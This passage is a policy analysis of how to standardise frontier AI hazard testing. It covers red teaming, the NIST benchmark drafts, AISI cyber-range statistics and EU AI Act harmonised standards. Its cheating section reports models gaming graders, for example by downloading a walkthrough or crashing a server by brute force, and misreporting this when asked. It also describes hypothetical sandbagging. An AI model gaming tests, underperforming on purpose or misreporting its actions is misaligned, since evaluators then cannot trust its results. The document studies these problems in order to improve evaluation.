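Scope is the easiest part to write down. It covers the model version, its tools, the harms being tested and whether the safeguards are on. Testers' access should match that of the attacker the developer fears. A team simulating someone who has stolen the model needs more than a public chat window, however skilled its members are. IAPS asked for outside testers to have sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources, and a standard can include a clause on each.

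Competence is harder to standardize. A team testing for pathogen risks plainly needs a biologist, but a degree in biology is little evidence that she can get round a model's refusals. Independently verified past findings would be better evidence. Even then, a standard can set only a minimum, and the best red teamers may be far above it.

A minimum number of attempts would be a poor measure of effort, because an automated tool can produce thousands of near-identical attempts overnight. Working hours, computing budget and the range of approaches are more informative but harder to check, and any figure set for them would need revision as the tools improve.

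A stopping rule could be a deadline, but it could also depend on what the team is still finding. Suppose that after 400 attempts a team has found 12 kinds of failure, 6 of which have appeared only once. A rule of thumb that statisticians owe to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind as

(kinds seen exactly once) / (number of attempts) = 6/400 = 1.5 per cent

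A standard could require the team to continue until this estimate falls below, say, 0.5 per cent. The estimate assumes that later attempts resemble earlier ones, so it can show that a team has nearly exhausted its present approach. It doesn't account for ideas that nobody on the team has had, and a lazy team could lower it by repeating similar attempts. The standard would therefore also need to require a check on the range of approaches tried.

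The report should contain all of the above, along with the failures, the unsuccessful lines of attack and the areas the team did not test. Another laboratory should be able to reproduce a failure from the team's records without having to reproduce the search that found it, just as a chemist can repeat a reaction without repeating the months of work that led to its discovery.

The standard should leave the choice of attacks open. A committee could still list known attacks in an annex and revise it often, as long as the standard also required the team to search for attacks beyond the list. Testing only the listed attacks would then not meet the standard, so the contractor who does the job overnight would no longer qualify.

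### Two teams and one severe failure

Even if part 7 became a strict standard with a clause for each of these matters, two suitably qualified teams could follow it and get very different results. Both might test the same version of a model, with the same scope and access and six weeks each. Team A could find a way to make the model help with a serious cyberattack, while Team B finds nothing more serious than rude replies.

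Both teams conform. If conformity depended on finding the failure, nobody could tell whether Team B had conformed until Team A had finished, and a team that tested a sound model could never conform. Team B may have missed the failure despite an honest, competent search, but a regulator could still look for defects in its work. The regulator might find in Team B's log that it spent five of the six weeks on variations of a single idea, which would breach a clause on the range of approaches.

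Let *d* be the chance that a conforming team finds a particular failure in the time allowed. If two teams work independently, the chance that exactly one of them finds it is 2*d*(1 − *d*). This is 50 per cent when *d* is 0.5 and still 18 per cent when *d* is 0.9, so a regulator should expect even good teams to disagree quite often.

Confirming Team A's finding shows that the model has the failure, and Team B's report doesn't change that. At most, Team B's report suggests that the failure takes some effort to find, which may matter when the regulator decides how urgently to require a fix.

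The more difficult situation is the one in which the regulator sees only Team B's clean report. How reassuring it is depends on *d* and on *q*, the chance before the test that a model of this kind has a severe failure. If teams never report a failure that isn't there, the chance that the model has one despite the clean report is

*q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*)

Suppose *q*, the chance before testing that the failure exists, is 30 per cent. If a conforming team would find the failure nine times in ten, a clean report lowers that chance to about 4 per cent. If the team would find it half the time, the chance is still about 18 per cent. If the team would find it one time in ten, the chance is 28 per cent and the regulator has learned almost nothing, though all three reports could carry the same statement of conformity.

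The regulator therefore needs an estimate of *d*, which the six clauses don't supply. Evaluators could get one by planting flaws in a model and counting how many of them qualified teams find, as software testers have long done. The estimate would be too high if planted flaws were easier to find than natural ones, but it would still give the regulator a better idea of what a clean report is worth than a certificate could. Without it, the regulator can conclude only that a team with certain skills and access searched a certain version for six weeks and found nothing severe.

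With *q* at 30 per cent and *d* at 0.5, two independent clean reports would lower the chance of a severe failure to about 10 per cent. But teams that trained on the same standard and started from the same annex may well overlook the same things, which would make the second report less informative. Standardisation has this drawback even if the standard never restricts the attacks. A committee could reduce it by requiring the second team to have a different background from the first.

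The developer may also have hired more teams than the regulator knows about. If it commissions three independent teams, each with an even chance of finding the failure, there is an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.5³) that at least one returns a clean report, which the developer can submit without the others. To prevent this, the developer would have to register each exercise before it begins and disclose all the results, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Rules about how a team conducts its tests would not prevent it.

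## Benchmark evaluation as a measurement method: the NIST drafts and the institutes' shared guidance

A benchmark evaluation runs a model on a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers by a set rule. Benchmarks are the easiest kind of hazard test to standardise because software carries out most of the evaluation and two laboratories can repeat each other's evaluations almost exactly, which two red teams cannot do. But a benchmark produces a score even when nobody has decided what the score should measure or estimated how large its error could be. In 2026 NIST published two documents that address these problems, and an international network of government institutes published a third.

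### The practices in NIST AI 800-2

NIST published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI, and that its practices reflect CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models with American organisations. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. Its page still offered only the draft in June, and the guidance the government institutes completed in July also links to the draft.

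The draft has three parts. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses nearly every practice in them. A ministry might want to know whether a new model is more useful to cyberattackers than its predecessor.

The ministry's evaluators first define their objective (practice 1.1). They might want to know how the model performs for a typical user, or how much a skilled attacker could get out of it. The draft notes that assessments of high-stakes risks may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour, and lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice.

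They then select benchmarks that fit the objective (practice 1.2). If the ministry worries about beginners breaking into small companies, a set of cryptography puzzles would be a poor choice, however well made. The evaluators also have to consider contamination, the possibility that the model saw the questions or answers during training. Unpublished questions reduce this risk, and NIST runs a separate programme that tests models on data it never releases.

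The second part covers the test itself. Evaluators design a protocol (practice 2.1) with four aims: comparability between models, external validity (similarity to real use), cost control and performance optimisation, which is NIST's term for elicitation. These aims can conflict. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, describes a set of cyber tests that limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. A token is a short piece of text, and a model allowed more tokens can work for longer. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do. The ministry would have to choose between comparable results and a fuller measure of capability, or pay for both tests.

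The evaluators then write the code, run the test while keeping track of the results (practice 2.3) and look for bugs (practice 2.4).

The third part covers analysis and reporting. Under practice 3.1, evaluators calculate the uncertainty that arises because the model may answer the same question differently each time and because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. The wording of the prompts can also shift the result without affecting the calculated uncertainty. Practice 3.2 covers sharing details, including results for individual questions and, as an emerging practice, transcripts of what the model did. Practice 3.3 covers qualifying claims. The ministry could report that the new model solved 22 of 40 tasks with certain tools and a certain budget, but it would need much more evidence to report that the model can break into small companies.

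The draft treats the number of trials per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, so two laboratories could follow all of its practices and still run different numbers of trials.

### What the comments would change

CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, so the ones available are those that their authors posted themselves.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective alongside capability. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They measured whether each model gave consistent results, handled changed conditions, could predict when it was likely to fail, and avoided serious harm when it did fail. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the models are now at least a year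 old.

Princeton University's most useful proposal for hazard evaluators is to make repeated runs a basic requirement. Two agents might each score about 70 per cent in a single run of 100 tasks, although one solves the same 70 every time and the other has a 70 per cent chance on every task. After five runs, the consistent agent would still have solved only 70 tasks, while the erratic one would probably have solved all or nearly all 100 at least once, because its chance of failing a given task five times is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002.

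An employer would probably prefer the consistent agent, because somebody else can do the 30 hard tasks, but an attacker who can keep trying would prefer the erratic one. So low reliability doesn't make a model safe, and a combined score that rewarded consistency could make the more dangerous agent look safer. The Princeton group asks for results from each run, which would help readers judge both usefulness and danger. It also asks for the distribution of severe failures, which would help because an average can hide a rare one.

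In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups, most of them concerned with civil rights or consumer protection, ask NIST to add discrimination to practice 1.1 as a kind of worst-case behaviour that evaluators must assess wherever civil-rights law applies. Under practice 1.2, they would have evaluators document whether a benchmark could detect unequal treatment. The alliance had tried the draft on models that recommend houses to buyers, and concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure.

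Much of the letter is phrased as requirements, which don't suit a voluntary document. But its main criticism applies equally to weapons and cyberattacks. The developer sets the objective, so it can follow the draft while testing only arithmetic. The letter also calls for advice on what to do when an evaluation finds a harm. For deliberate misuse, that advice fits better in NIST AI 800-1, the draft on misuse risk listed in NIST's *Guidelines* (2024).

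In the housing test, people who checked the raw data found invented answers and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) raises a different problem, that insurers and certifiers may rely on results they lack the technical knowledge to interpret.

NIST has started other documents on evaluation. One is the outline of a "zero draft", a text meant to complement ISO/IEC standards on AI testing. Another, AI 200-2, was open for comment until 6 October 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations.

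### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in NIST AI 800-3

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), a completed report from February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

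Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that a model answers question *i* correctly. For a benchmark of *n* questions,

benchmark accuracy = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

generalized accuracy = the average of *p* over all similar questions

The usual estimate of both is the share of answers that are correct. They differ in how uncertain that estimate is. If the evaluator asks each question *m* times, and the questions are a random sample of the population, the variance of the estimate is

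*W* / (*nm*) for benchmark accuracy

*B* / *n* + *W* / (*nm*) for generalized accuracy

*W* is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), which measures how inconsistent the model is on a single question. *B* is the variance of *p* between questions. Asking each question more times shrinks the term with *W* but not *B* / *n*, which shrinks only if the evaluator adds questions.

The consistent agent has a *W* of zero, so one run gives its exact benchmark accuracy, 70 per cent. Its *B* is about 0.21, which puts its generalized accuracy between about 61 and 79 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Repeating the same 100 tasks does not narrow that range. The erratic agent has a *B* of zero, so its benchmark and generalized accuracies are the same. Running the tasks five times instead of once reduces the uncertainty from about plus or minus 9 percentage points to about plus or minus 4.

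The report also demonstrates a method called a generalized linear mixed model, which statisticians have long used in other fields. In its simplest form, the log-odds that AI model *j* succeeds at item *i* are the sum of an effect for the model and an effect for the item:

ln(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *β*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ, where *u*ᵢ ~ N(0, *σ*²)

Here *β*ⱼ is the ability of the AI model, and *u*ᵢ is positive for an easy item and negative for a hard one. The item effects are "random" because the method treats them as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. If *β* is 1, the model has a 73 per cent chance of answering an item of average difficulty (*u* = 0) correctly and a 27 per cent chance on a hard one with *u* = −2. To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the chance of a correct answer over the whole bell curve. With *σ* = 2, the result is about 65 per cent, which is lower than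 73 because hard items reduce the chance by more than correspondingly easy items raise it.

Fitting several AI models together uses each model's answers to help show which items are hard, but it requires additional assumptions. The simple form above assumes that each item is equally hard for all the models, which could be false if one developer had trained its model on similar items.

Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave nearly the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simpler methods, with narrower intervals. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. When that happens, a developer can truthfully claim that its model is better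 on the benchmark, but hasn't established that it is better at that kind of question in general.

Separating *B* from *W* also revealed a difference that the average scores had hidden. A set of models averaged about 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about whether arguments are valid. Compared with the argument task, the models' results on the penguin task were more consistent when the same question was repeated but varied more from one question to another.

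NIST also found that the difficulty ratings question writers gave to GPQA-Diamond items were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Hazard evaluators should therefore be careful with labels such as "beginner" and "expert", since a model that fails a beginner's task may still complete an expert's.

The choice of statistical method can affect how strong a result looks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers. The difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2 was borderline in a simpler paired test (*p* = 0.046) but very clear in the study's mixed model, which included a random effect for each paper reviewed (*p* < 0.001). Evaluators should choose the method before they see the results, or report both analyses.

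None of the three benchmarks tests for a severe hazard, and generalized accuracy is only partly suited to measuring hazards. It averages over similar tasks as if they were picked at random, but an attacker picks the easiest way in. A model that fails 95 per cent of break-in tasks and reliably succeeds at the rest scores low on both kinds of accuracy, but it would still be very useful to someone attacking a company with a weakness it can exploit.

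### The institutes' shared guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) consists of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The document builds on NIST AI 800-2 and follows much of its structure, but is written for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have developed.

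No recognised standards body has approved the institutes' shared guidance, so it is not a standard. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, listed eight areas on which network members agreed, such as setting clear objectives and reporting uncertainty. The institutes call this "consensus", but it was agreement only among themselves, not consensus in the formal sense.

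The document covers existing automated tests, mainly of capability. It excludes red teaming and other safeguard tests, agentic evaluations (in which the model uses tools over many steps), assessments that need specialist expertise, tests of a model's tendencies, and studies of human uplift. It also does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results.

Those exclusions rule out most of a frontier hazard evaluation. The document covers only one of the methods AISI uses, automated question sets. The network chose automated tests because new third-party evaluators will probably run them first. It notes that many of the document's practices also suit agents, and AISI expects the next guidance to focus particularly on agents.

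The most detailed advice is about elicitation. Evaluators should keep a record of every setting they try, what they changed and why, and whether the model's safeguards were on. They should also divide the test items into three sets that do not overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for looking at how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the items, for improving prompts and settings;
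- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 per cent, which nobody looks at until the tuning is complete.

The division keeps tuning separate from the final score but makes that score less precise. If a laboratory has 200 questions about handling pathogens and a model answers 70 per cent correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 63 to 76 per cent. With only 50 questions left for evaluation, the same score gives an interval of about 56 to 81 per cent. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb. A laboratory with thousands of questions could tune on a much smaller share, while one with two cyber ranges can hardly divide them.

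Several other recommendations concern faults that would not show in a final score. If a language model marks the answers, evaluators should check a sample of its marks against human marks. They should also check whether the company running the model has served a degraded version, partly by comparing early results with the developer's published scores. This comparison helps find faults in the set-up, but an evaluator who stops looking for faults once the scores match could repeat the developer's mistakes.

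In its section on debugging, NAAIMES also recommends reporting uncertainty, for example with confidence intervals. The document has no equivalent of the third part of NIST AI 800-2, which covers analysis and reporting, so an evaluator who follows the NAAIMES document still needs the NIST documents or a statistician for that work.

### Three successes in ten, then six

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a later version from the same model's training had finished it in 6 of 10.

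The success rate doubled, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of it. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty when there are few attempts. For a success rate *p̂* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, it is

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Checkpoint | Successes | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
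| Reported in April | 3 of 10 | about 11 to 60 per cent |
| Reported in May | 6 of 10 | about 31 to 83 per cent |

The intervals overlap a good deal, but overlap alone doesn't show that two rates are the same, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference. A common method that combines the two Wilson intervals puts the newer checkpoint's true success rate anywhere from 12 percentage points lower to 60 points higher than the older one's. If the two checkpoints were equally able and the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, the totals would still have differed by three or more about 37 per cent of the time.

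AISI was probably right that the newer checkpoint was stronger, because that checkpoint also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had not finished it. But the results from "The Last Ones" alone couldn't establish the improvement, and GPT-5.5's 3 out of 10 on that range doesn't show that it was as able as the earlier checkpoint.

A rule for reporting such results should require:

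- the exact checkpoint, its tools and token budget, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the number of attempts and successes, and whether the evaluator fixed the number of attempts beforehand;
- an interval, the method used to calculate it, and what it covers;
- an interval for the difference, if the report claims that one model is better than another;
- how far each attempt got.

The requirement to say what an interval covers is important here because ten attempts at one range amount to a benchmark with a single item. They give an estimate of *W* but not of *B*, because measuring the variance between ranges requires more than one range. The Wilson intervals therefore describe how often each checkpoint would finish "The Last Ones" and do not extend to other company networks.

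The rule should not set a minimum precision for reporting results. An evaluator would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so this could take 4 billion tokens per checkpoint. Some decisions also don't need the comparison. Three genuine successes are enough to show that the earlier checkpoint could finish the range, and an official planning for the worst should pay attention to the upper end of that checkpoint's interval, 60 per cent.

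Evaluators can also make better use of a small number of trials. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues a test where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a free program that calculates intervals from a spreadsheet of results and marks models that are statistically tied. Such tools would make it hard for a small laboratory to argue that intervals are too much work.

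Predicting results beyond the number of trials run needs more care. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) compares ways of using five trials per task to predict measures of repeated success over 60 attempts. Simple calculations from each task's own success rate were wrong by 13 to 15 percentage points on average. First estimating how success rates varied across all the tasks reduced the error to between 1 and 7 points. Without extrapolation, the simple calculation did better on two of the three datasets. A report should therefore distinguish the success rate an evaluator observed from any prediction of what a persistent attacker would achieve.

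### Elicitation, validity and cheating

More attempts would narrow the intervals, but only for the set-up that AISI used. The earlier checkpoint's performance on the range was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with more. An attacker with a larger token budget or better software might have a success rate outside the interval. A reporting rule can require evaluators to publish results at several token budgets, as AISI did, so that readers can see whether performance had levelled off.

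Statistics also cannot show whether the range resembles a real target. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Even 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts at the range would not settle that question, although the interval around the success rate would be very narrow.

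The evaluator also has to check how the model succeeded. Hamin and Edelman, who worked on this at CAISI in 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. They distinguish two kinds. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

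CAISI searched its old test logs and found both kinds of cheating. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes how GPT-5 downloaded an online walkthrough for a capture-the-flag task and submitted the flag printed in it. GPT-4o was supposed to make a server stop responding by exploiting a particular software vulnerability, but instead sent it endless random data until it failed. Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3 per cent of logs on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and at least 4.8 per cent on an internal test of known vulnerabilities. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

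Later models have also tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in an AISI study of cyber tests did so. When AISI asked them about it, they did not reliably report what they had done, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026). AISI counts any out-of-scope or rule-breaking action aimed at a shortcut as cheating, even if the attempt fails, whereas CAISI's definition requires the model to solve the task. The two institutes' cheating rates will not be comparable until they agree on a definition, and a standards committee could do that job well.

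Even rare cheating can matter when there are only ten attempts. If a reviewer found that one of three successes on a range had depended on a password left in a file by mistake, the result would fall from 3 of 10 to 2 of 10, and the interval would move from 11–60 per cent to about 6–51 per cent.

It isn't always obvious that such a success should be discounted. GPT-4o failed to show that it could exploit the vulnerability, but it did take the server down, and a real attacker might be satisfied with that. Successes that rely on searching the internet are also debatable, since real attackers do that all the time. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* bases the decision on the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing something wrong. This works only if the evaluator has stated the intent precisely, because the same transcript counts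 as a success if the evaluation tests whether the model can disable the server, but not if it tests whether the model can exploit the vulnerability.

CAISI has since rewritten its task rules and restricted internet access. It runs coding tests offline, but in cyber tests it lets models install software and visit approved sites. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also warns against rules so strict that they prevent legitimate methods, since the test would then understate what the model could do in real use. It recommends that benchmark developers state publicly which tools and restrictions apply. CAISI had seen the need for this when it read other evaluators' transcripts and found that they ran a well-known coding benchmark without internet access, while CAISI ran it with access.

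Reading transcripts is the main way to catch cheating, but there are too many for people to read. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI gives each transcript to several language models, along with the intended solution and examples of cheating, then combines their judgments. Humans confirmed the cases of successful cheating that CAISI reported, but the models may have missed others.

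A model that deliberately fails would be harder to catch. If a model could finish the range but deliberately failed all 100 attempts, the 95 per cent interval for its success rate would be about 0 to 4 per cent. That would be correct for how often the model finishes the range when it behaves that way, but would badly underestimate what it can do.

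## Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity under the EU AI Act

The NIST drafts and the institutes' shared guidance are voluntary, and following them gives a developer no special legal position in Europe. But if the European Commission requested a European standard, is satisfied with the result and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that anyone who follows the standard has met the legal duties it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity, and a European standard drafted at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard.

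EU product laws commonly set requirements in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, expected this to be harder for AI because precise standards are difficult to write for such a new and complex technology. They warned that without good standards, compliance would be expensive and enforcement inconsistent.

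### From request to presumption

A standard goes through five stages before it has this legal effect.

1. Request. The Commission sends the European standards organisations a standardisation request, which identifies the legal requirements that the standards should cover. Under Article 40 of the AI Act it must first consult the Board, where the member states sit, and other interested parties. The standards organisations can decline a request.

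2. Drafting. For AI, the work goes to JTC 21. According to the European Commission's FAQ on AI standards, its officials attend the committee's meetings as counsellors and observers. They don't draft, but they can point out early that a text is drifting away from the law.

3. Assessment. Once CEN and CENELEC have published the standard, the Commission examines whether its substance matches the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* notes that for this law the Commission does the assessment itself.

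4. Citation. If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision that publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, as it explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

5. Presumption. From then on, an authority that doubts a provider's conformity has to disprove it. (A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name.)

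Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and has followed a cited standard on accuracy. An authority that thinks the software is inaccurate has to show that it is. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the company could have used its own method instead, but it would then have had to convince the authority that the method was good enough, which means more work and more legal risk.

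According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". This limit matters a great deal for hazards. Each cited standard therefore comes with an annex that matches the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses, which providers can use to check what the presumption covers.

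Several documents that resemble harmonised standards give no presumption of conformity. One is ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard, whose goals and definitions don't match those of the quality management system that the Act requires, according to the Commission's FAQ. Another is a technical report that JTC 21 is preparing on how the new standards fit together. Its abstract, given in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, explicitly rules out a presumption. Codes of practice also have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

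### Common specifications

The Commission depends on private standards organisations to write harmonised standards. As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act, which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged, lets the Commission write the technical rules itself. These rules, called common specifications, give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, and the presumption is limited in the same way.

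The Commission can't use this power whenever it likes. It must have requested a harmonised standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- no standards organisation accepted the request;
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline;
- they do not sufficiently address concerns about fundamental rights;
- they do not comply with the request.

The Official Journal must also not already list a standard that covers the requirements, and the Commission must not expect to list one within a reasonable period. The Commission then consults an advisory forum and submits its draft specifications to a committee of the member states. If it later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

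Common specifications are slightly harder to ignore than standards, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. But the grounds for adopting them are poorly suited to hazards. If a standard arrived on time and respected fundamental rights but contained a weak test for cyberattack skills, the Commission could adopt common specifications only by arguing that the standard did not comply with its request. The success of that argument would depend on how precisely the request had described the test.

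The European Ombudsman asked the Commission whether it would consider replacing deficient AI standards with common specifications. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported in January 2026 that the Commission was drafting guidelines in case the delayed standards were not ready in time. Providers can use guidelines to see how the Commission interprets the law, but unlike harmonised standards and common specifications, guidelines carry no presumption of conformity under Articles 40 and 41.

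In October 2026 the Commission proposed to revise the general rules on European standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the proposal would clarify when common specifications are available and let companies use interim outputs to support conformity. The Parliament and the Council must still agree to it.

### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

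The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. It regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

A high-risk AI system is used in a sensitive area, such as education or recruitment, or is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Such systems must meet requirements for things such as data quality, human oversight and robustness. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do many different tasks, and companies build systems on top of it. The most capable are classed as GPAI models with systemic risk, and their providers have extra duties. Frontier hazard evaluation concerns this last category almost entirely.

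Article 40 provides for harmonised standards under both sets of rules. It also requires the Commission to issue standardisation requests for both "without undue delay", though for models it adds "as applicable".

So far the Commission has issued requests for high-risk systems. The first, M/593, dates from 2023, before the Act was law. The Commission revised it in 2025 through M/613, to match the final text. The European Commission's text of M/613 describes the presumption only in terms of high-risk systems and Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for them. Between them, the two requests cover ten areas:

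- risk management;
- governance and quality of datasets;
- record keeping;
- transparency for users;
- human oversight;
- accuracy;
- robustness;
- cybersecurity;
- quality management;
- conformity assessment.

A few of these sound relevant to frontier hazards, but cybersecurity here means protecting an AI system from attackers, not assessing whether the system could help someone attack a hospital. Similarly, robustness means that a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual, and a robust model could still explain how to culture a pathogen.

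There is no sign that the Commission had issued or announced a standardisation request for GPAI models by December 2026. A May version of its FAQ stated that the standards then in development "focus specifically on high-risk AI systems". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* said that a request for models had yet to be drafted and that its timing would depend on how well the Code of Practice works. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission had chosen to test the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The Commission may have changed its plans since, but the decision it published in October 2026 again concerned standards for high-risk systems.

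The missing request also blocks the fallback. Article 41 allows common specifications for GPAI models, but only after the Commission has requested a standard for them and the request has failed in one of the four ways. Until it makes one, it can't use Article 41 for frontier models at all. (Article 56 gives it a separate power to set common rules if a code of practice proves inadequate.)

The duties for GPAI models have applied to frontier developers since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, but there is no standard for these duties and no request for one. The standards now being written are for high-risk systems, whose main duties the Digital Omnibus postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

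A harmonised standard would also do less for a GPAI model provider than it does for some makers of high-risk products. Certain product laws let a manufacturer that has applied harmonised standards assess its own product without an outside body, which can save a lot of money. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may keep that option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements for high-risk systems. GPAI models don't go through this kind of outside certification, so their providers would gain only the presumption of conformity.

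### EN 18286, the first cited standard

The first AI standard to complete all five stages was EN 18286:2026, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. In the three months between those dates, following the standard did not yet give a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC expected the citation later in the year (*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026).

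EN 18286 gives requirements and guidance for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It applies to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector and, according to its abstract, is mainly for those that put high-risk systems on the market.

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have, among other things, written procedures for testing the system before, during and after development, and to decide how often to carry them out. Providers also need arrangements for managing data and risks, reporting serious incidents, keeping records and making staff accountable.

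This helps only indirectly with frontier hazards. Suppose a developer puts its frontier model into a recruitment product and follows EN 18286 in full. As with ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor would look at the developer's procedures and records. The developer could pass without testing the model's knowledge of pathogens, because the risks to manage are those of recruitment. A quality management standard has no threshold for a dangerous capability and no method for measuring one. It also applies to the provider of a system, while the duty to look for systemic risks falls on the provider of the model. The developer in this example is both, and would have to meet each set of duties separately.

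It is also unclear whether the citation gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the duty that EN 18286 was written to support. Article 40(1) gives a presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 17 is in Section 3, so read literally, Article 40(1) does not cover it. The Digital Omnibus added a paragraph to Article 40(2) that asks for further standards to help companies comply with the Act and product laws together, and this paragraph refers to a presumption for both sections. The legislators evidently thought that the presumption covered both sections, or should, but they did not change the wording of Article 40(1). A court would probably give weight to the purpose of the citation, but a cautious provider might not want to rely on that.

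### Article 55(1)(a): standardised and state of the art

Article 55 sets extra duties for providers of GPAI models with systemic risk. Paragraph 1(a) requires them to evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

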